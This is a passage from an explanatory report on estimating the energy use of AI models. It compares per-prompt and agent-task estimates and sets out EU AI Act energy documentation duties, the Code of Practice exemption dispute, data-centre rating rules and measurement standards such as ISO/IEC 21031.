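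CLEER handles Gemini separately because Google runs it on TPUs, and the Sustainable AI Group knows of no accessible tool for measuring their energy use directly. CLEER starts from Google's own accelerator figure and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed, the published power of the chips, and assumptions about how Google deploys them. The Gemini estimates therefore can't serve as an independent check on Google's disclosure.

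The main findings concern differences between models and kinds of use:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- The most capable tiers, such as Claude Opus, use nearly four times as much as light tiers such as Claude Haiku.
- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
- On the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat session, and a heavy one over 100 times as much.
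- Release date has no meaningful relationship with energy.

Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, reports that Anthropic's models ranked highest, and stresses that the figures are estimates. The absolute figures also depend on settings such as PUE. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a PUE of 1.45 by default, while Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres. Using 1.45 instead of 1.09 raises a total by about a third. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that if providers think the estimates are wrong, they should "prove it with some actual data". CLEER is designed so that such data can replace the corresponding estimates.

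### Why newer models need not use less

The release-date finding and Google's 33-fold fall can both be true. CLEER compares different models processing the same number of tokens, whereas Google followed one product, in which both the model and the length of the answers could change.

An extreme hypothetical case shows how both can be true. A company runs its app on a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt, and it also has a small model that uses 0.24 Wh. A year later, it releases new versions of both and moves the app to the small one. The app's median energy per prompt falls 33-fold, even though each new version uses as much energy per prompt as the one it replaced.

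CLEER's comparison also doesn't capture improvements outside the model. Better serving software or machines running closer to capacity can reduce energy use for old and new models alike, so comparing them at one moment won't show the gain. CLEER also doesn't hold answer quality constant. If a 2026 model uses as much energy per token as a 2025 model but can solve harder problems, the energy needed for a given quality of answer may still have fallen.

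### Putting the estimates on one boundary

Google's paper shows how much the measurement method alone can change an energy figure. Two benchmarks of the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources and records what each one counts. Of the 132 with an energy value, 127 include accelerators, 112 include the rest of the server, 94 fully include building overhead, and only one fully includes idle machines. The paper then converts the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building overhead. It multiplies estimates that cover only accelerators by 1.72 (1 / 0.58), because accelerators made up 58% of Google's full count.

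Google's two figures allow a test of that factor:

$$0.10\ \text{Wh} \times 1.72 = 0.17\ \text{Wh}$$

The result is still 28% below 0.24 Wh because of differences in how busy the machines were. Accelerators used 0.10 Wh per prompt in the most efficient data centres but 0.14 Wh across the whole fleet, and multiplying 0.14 by 1.72 gives 0.24. The 2.4-fold difference between Google's figures is therefore the product of 1.72 for the boundary and 1.4 for the choice of data centres. A conversion factor that corrects for the boundary doesn't correct for a benchmark that keeps its machines busier than a real service does.

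The factor also includes Google's idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary is meant to exclude. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. This small flaw hardly affects the database, since only three estimates need the factor.

After conversion, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still run from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. Most of that spread comes from comparing different systems, from a small open-weight model to ChatGPT as estimated in 2023. The five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. One is Google's measurement, one is Altman's statement, and three are calculations by different groups. Epoch AI published its calculation before Google or OpenAI had released a figure, so it can't have been fitted to theirs.

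That agreement doesn't extend to energy per token. Llopis-Garcia compared published per-query figures with estimates from a separate token-based method. The published figures were 2.4 to 7.2 times his estimates if a mid-sized model had produced the answers, and 0.7 to 1.6 times if a frontier model had. Google's disclosure omits the token count and the model behind the median prompt, so outsiders can't tell which comparison applies.

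For other tasks the evidence is thinner, as Bahi's reference values show:

| Task | Reference value, Wh | Range, Wh | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 2 |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 |

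One modelling study supplies nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value. Its lead author, Nidhal Jegham, also led the technical report on CLEER, so agreement between the study and the report on reasoning models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### The energy of an agent task

An agent calls its model many times during one job, and each call includes the growing record of the job so far. The server caches intermediate results to avoid processing the whole record again. Reading from the cache takes less energy than processing new text, but no provider discloses how much less.

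The agent values in *TokWatt* come from two analysts who each multiplied the token counts in logs of their own coding work by assumed energy factors. One used 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache. With these factors, a hypothetical job with 20,000 output tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 2 million cached tokens would use 39 Wh for output, 39 Wh for new input and 78 Wh for cached input, or 156 Wh in total. The other analyst assumed that a cached token uses between 1% and 25% as much energy as a new input token. Applying those limits to the same job gives 86 Wh and 273 Wh, so the estimate varies about threefold depending on this undisclosed ratio.

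Under Bahi's reference value, a delegated task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. CLEER's factor is 27, but it compares whole sessions on the same model, and a chat session can contain many answers.

The uncertainty matters because agents could account for most of the energy used. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the average draw would be about 63 GW, close to the projected figure for all the world's data centres in 2026. Without the agent tasks, it would be under 0.3 GW. The calculation illustrates scale and is not a forecast, but it shows why measuring the energy agents use would be more useful than making the chat figures more precise.

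### From a typical query to an annual total

A university or company can estimate its AI electricity use by multiplying its number of prompts by a published figure such as 0.24 Wh. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Nathan Garland and Ryan Heneghan of Griffith University model how inaccurate this estimate can be. They simulate six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four model designs based on published open-weight models.

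The median request in their simulation uses 0.297 Wh, close to the company figures, though they did not use those figures for calibration. The mean is higher, at 0.797 Wh, because the most demanding 10% of requests use 58% of the energy. A hundred requests would therefore use about 80 Wh, compared with about 30 Wh if every request used the median amount.

Agents widen the gap because one visible prompt can start several model calls. In the model, a university with 20,000 students sends about 17.2 million prompts in 2026. Multiplying that number by the median energy gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, while the full simulation gives 17.3, or 3.4 times as much. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the simulation gives 15 times the median-based estimate. Agents account for 78% of the electricity in that scenario, up from 8%. Multiplying the number of model calls by the mean energy still gives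 only 39% of the total, because agent calls are longer than average.

These factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks, and the 2026 total has a range of 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours. The existence of a gap between median and mean is more certain than its exact size, because any service that handles both quick questions and long reasoning will have one.

Garland and Heneghan want providers to state, along with any energy figure:

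- the functional unit, and the number of tokens in the input and output
- whether the figure is a mean, a median or something else
- the class of model and hardware, and how busy the machines were
- the equipment included, the PUE and the allowance for reserve capacity
- the place and period behind any carbon figure

Google's 2025 paper includes much of the information needed to interpret its energy figure, but it doesn't give token counts or identify the model that served the median prompt. Sam Altman provided almost none of this information when he reported that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh.

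## Reporting duties and formal standards, 2024 to 2026

Google, OpenAI and Mistral chose what to publish about their energy use and how to count it. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document energy consumption. But the Act does not set a method of measurement, and only authorities can see the results.

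### What the AI Act requires

The duty is one entry in Annex XI, the Act's list of technical documentation. Under the adopted text (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the provider must record the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the provider doesn't know the figure, it may estimate it from the computational resources used.

An invented case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose training took $C = 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act's main threshold for classifying a model as posing "systemic risk". Each accelerator can do $s = 10^{15}$ operations per second and has a rated power of $p = 0.7$ kW. In practice the chips reach only a fraction $u$ of their rated speed, so the energy in kilowatt-hours is

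$$E = \frac{C}{3600\,s\,u} \times p \times \text{PUE}$$

A provider that assumes $u = 0.5$ and ignores the data center's overhead energy gets 3.9 million kWh. One that assumes $u = 0.3$ and a PUE of 1.6 gets 10.4 million kWh. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) cites 1.6 as the EU average PUE. Both results are estimates from computational resources, and the annex gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

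The duty falls on the company that develops the model, not on businesses that use it. According to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 guide by the law firm White & Case, the Commission's AI Office can demand the documentation without notice, and breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Paragraph 7 of *Article 53* makes whatever the authorities obtain subject to confidentiality rules. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, listed in Annex XII, which does not include energy use.

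According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), a model is exempt if it has a free and open-source licence and its parameters, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It does little to limit what people can learn about inference energy, since anyone can download an exempt model and measure its energy use. But nobody can determine from a finished model how much energy its training used.

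The Act offers ways to supply the missing method. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods itself through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), so that providers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Under the slower route in Article 40(2), the Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on resource performance. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact, with clear objectives and indicators, but White & Case found that nobody had yet written one.

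Irina Orssich, then the Commission's head of AI policy, explained in November 2024 why the Act itself has no method for measuring AI's energy use. She said that "it was hardly possible to measure it" and that the negotiators had found no measurable legal wording (Euronews, 2024). NIST had reached much the same judgement four months earlier.

| Date | What happens under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
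| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 August 2028 | First Commission report on progress with energy standards, which may recommend binding measures |

On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law amending the Act, and the Council approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The energy duty appears to remain, because in October the European Ombudsman was still urging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data. Details may still have changed, so a provider should check the dates and wording above against the amended text.

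### Whether the duty covers inference

Lawyers disagree about whether "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI includes the energy used to run it. The preceding entry covers the computing resources "used to train the model". These are the only computing resources on the list, so the option to estimate unknown energy use from computing resources seems to refer to training too. Article 40(2) also supports excluding the energy used to run the model. As quoted by SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, it covers the energy that high-risk AI systems use over their lifecycle, but only the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models.

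The broad reading relies on the energy entry, which contains no such limit. The drafters wrote "to train" one line earlier and could have repeated it if they had meant training alone.

Ebert and colleagues considered inference unaddressed in the Act and proposed an interpretation that would include it. *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a paper on the same provisions, also lists the exclusion of inference among the Act's main shortcomings. Practice has since moved towards including inference. The official documentation form of July 2025 covers training and, where applicable, inference, and the Commission's 2026 consultation on measurement covered both, though neither document has the force of a court ruling.

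Including inference would also create a practical problem, because an inference figure needs a functional unit and depends on the hardware, which the provider often doesn't own. Annex XI specifies neither the unit nor the hardware.

### The Code of Practice and its exemption

The documentation form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary guidelines that industry, civil society and academics wrote to help providers comply. In the transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) released in July 2025, signatories commit to documenting their models and keeping that documentation up to date.

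Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) reports that a provider may claim an exemption from reporting energy on the form if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". The exemption would mostly apply to companies that rent their chips from a cloud service and can't read the energy meters.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected within weeks. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he wanted the Commission to close the gap when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. By the end of October, Lagodinsky had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration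 in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption contradicts the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable, according to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Lagodinsky has a good case under the text of Annex XI, which already allows an estimate when data are missing. A company that rents chips normally knows how many it rented and for how long, because it paid for them. If it used 1,000 accelerators with a rated power of 700 W for 30 days, the rated-power estimate would be 504,000 kWh before building overhead and 806,000 kWh with a PUE of 1.6. A company that doesn't know the PUE can still make an estimate, though a less certain one. A provider that pays for a finished training run might never learn which chips were used, but it could still report what it does know.

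Giving data-centre customers better rights to energy data would also reduce the problem. Ebert and colleagues describe a 2023 German law that requires data-centre operators to tell customers each year how much energy is directly attributable to them. A provider that trains a model in a data centre covered by this law would have little reason to claim the exemption.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, under case number 3162/2025/MIK, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains that she asked the Commission to answer the concerns about energy reporting and justify its view that it can't assess individual parts of the Code. Another question concerned approving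 the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky had proposed this to ensure uniform application, along with an amendment to the Code. Approving the Code before amending it would give the exemption general validity too.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), encourages the Commission to act, but an Ombudsman cannot amend the Code.

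### The Commission's work on a measurement framework

While the inquiry was open, the Commission was collecting material for a common method. In 2024 it had invited bids for a study on measuring and promoting energy-efficient AI, and in April 2026 it launched a consultation for that study. The consultation was open until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The aims were to develop a measurement framework for the AI Act and possibly to design an energy and emissions label for AI.

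The Commission asked developers, deployers and suppliers which data they could actually obtain, at both the training and the inference stage. Spencer Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists the kinds of data:

- computing resources, such as operation counts, numerical precision, power draw and load
- electricity use, from either software or hardware meters
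- the hardware models, their configuration and location, and the data centre's overhead
- the measurement methods, assumptions and energy supply behind the figures

Such a list would let a reader see why two figures differ, but to make them comparable the Commission would also have to fix the boundary and the workload. The consultation did cover the suitability of different performance indicators, and a label would depend heavily on which were chosen. In the AI Energy Score, a model's star rating can change when the set of tested models changes.

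Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reported that the AI Office would publish a summary based on aggregated data. A framework from this study could form the basis of a delegated act under Article 53(5). Until the Commission adopts a method, providers can keep choosing their own.

### Ratings for data centres

EU reporting on data centres is further along. Rules from 2023 and 2024 require operators with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report energy, water and other data to a European database every year. According to Ebert and colleagues, operators normally have to measure energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the backup system between the grid and the servers. Measuring at the servers would be more accurate, but a company that rents out space often has no access to its tenants' machines. For AI, Ebert and colleagues still recommend measuring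 at the servers and adding up the energy used by every server involved in the work.

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The draft that Spencer Jones described in April had classes for energy and water efficiency and a colour-coded electronic label like those on household appliances. The energy class is based on PUE, and the water class on the amount of water used per unit of computing energy. In June, *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that a dispute over nuclear power was delaying a sustainability label.

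The scheme rates buildings, and PUE does not measure how efficiently the machines inside do their work. Suppose one data centre uses 1,000 kWh of computing energy for a job at a PUE of 1.1, and another uses 500 kWh for the same job at a PUE of 1.4. The first uses 1,100 kWh in total and the second uses 700 kWh, yet the first has the better PUE. Using less computing energy can even worsen the ratio. If cooling and power conversion take a fixed 200 kWh, cutting computing energy from 1,000 to 800 kWh raises the PUE from 1.2 to 1.25.

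The database is also of limited use to outsiders, because the Commission publishes its sustainability indicators only in aggregate. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports has challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Even if the challenge succeeds, figures for whole buildings won't show how much energy a single model used unless the operator also records which machines ran it.

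### International and European standards

ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (July 2025), numbered ISO/IEC TR 20226, is a 61-page technical report (TR) from the two organizations' joint subcommittee on AI. It gives an overview and "potential metrics", but it isn't a measurement standard. ISO's catalogue shows its status as "International Standard published", which is easy to misread because technical reports provide information but set no requirements.

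The chapter on measurement has many entries, including CPU energy, GPU energy, PUE, water and an "energy-precision ratio". The contents list in ISO/IEC's preview puts the entries for energy consumption, CPU energy, GPU energy and accelerated processing units on one page, which leaves room for definitions but hardly for a test procedure with a fixed workload. A company could follow the report closely and still choose its own measurement boundary.

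ISO/IEC 21031:2024 does prescribe a calculation. It is an international standard for software in general, published in March 2024 and originally written by the Green Software Foundation. Its result, the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), is a rate of emissions:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{E \times I + M}{R}$$

$E$ is the energy used, including energy used by hardware held in reserve, $I$ is the carbon intensity of the local grid, $M$ is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, and $R$ is the number of functional units. Purchased carbon offsets don't count. To find $M$, the user multiplies the total emissions from making and disposing of the hardware by the share of its life and the share of its capacity that the software reserves.

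For example, suppose a server causes 4,800 kg of such emissions over a life of 48 months, and a chatbot reserves half the server for one month. The chatbot's share is 4,800 × 1/48 × 1/2, or 50 kg. Suppose it also uses 1,000 kWh and processes 100 million tokens that month. At 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly the Green Software Foundation's value for Germany, its score is 4 grams per 1,000 tokens. On Sweden's grid, at about 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same energy use gives a score of 0.7 grams. Anyone who calculates the score properly has to determine $E$ and could report it separately.

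The general standard leaves $R$ open, but the foundation's extension, SCI for AI, sets it to tokens for language models, images for image generation, seconds for video and workflows for agents. It also sets separate boundaries for model developers and operators. Most published figures lack such agreed units and boundaries, but some of the units don't count inefficiency against a model. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same answer can get the same score per token. For training, providers may choose a score per arithmetic operation, which doesn't penalize unnecessary operations. The foundation acknowledges that the extension is still evolving, that hardware makers rarely publish the data needed for $M$, and that nobody has to verify the scores.

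The European standards are further behind. SDIA notes that the Commission sent its request to the standards bodies in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the energy standards as not yet delivered and the detailed documentation requirements as undefined. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, do have a standard for calculating PUE, EN 50600-4-2, which the EU's data-centre rules refer to. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* drew attention to how little of the process outsiders can see.

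| Document | Type and status | Method or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 21031:2024 | International standard, published March 2024 | Prescribes a formula for carbon per functional unit |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025 | Technical report, published July 2025 | Guidance and possible metrics |
| SCI for AI | Green Software Foundation extension of ISO/IEC 21031 | Prescribes boundaries and units for AI |
| EN 50600-4-2 | European standard, in use for data centres | Prescribes how to calculate PUE |
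| Standards under Article 40(2) | Requested, listed as undelivered by the German regulator | None yet |

### Public or confidential figures

Even a perfect measurement method would not settle who should see the results. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* argues for public access, so that customers can consider energy use when they choose and providers have to compete on it. The Green Software Foundation adds that researchers need the data. Providers have disclosed little voluntarily, which supports the case for public access.

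The main argument for confidentiality is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets, which Article 53 expressly protects. Someone who knows a company's chips could use the training formula above to estimate, from a model's training energy, how much computing went into it. Energy per answer could help rivals estimate the model's size and the company's costs. Under confidential reporting, a regulator can also demand details that no company would publish, such as hardware counts and load over time, and use them to check the headline figure.

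There is also a case for keeping reporting voluntary, at least for now. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2024 would have had NIST bring experts together on methods and then develop a voluntary reporting system. Companies that adopt SCI for AI today may have to change their systems when official European standards arrive. A legal duty to publish figures without a common method could also mislead buyers, because they would be comparing precise numbers with different measurement boundaries.

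These arguments are stronger for training than for inference. A training total reveals more about a company's strategy and is of little use to buyers. Energy per task on a fixed workload would help buyers choose a model, and companies could report it without disclosing their hardware or number of users. The AI Office could require companies to publish this figure and could check it against supporting records that stay confidential. The AI Energy Score, by contrast, relies on closed-model providers to report their own results accurately.
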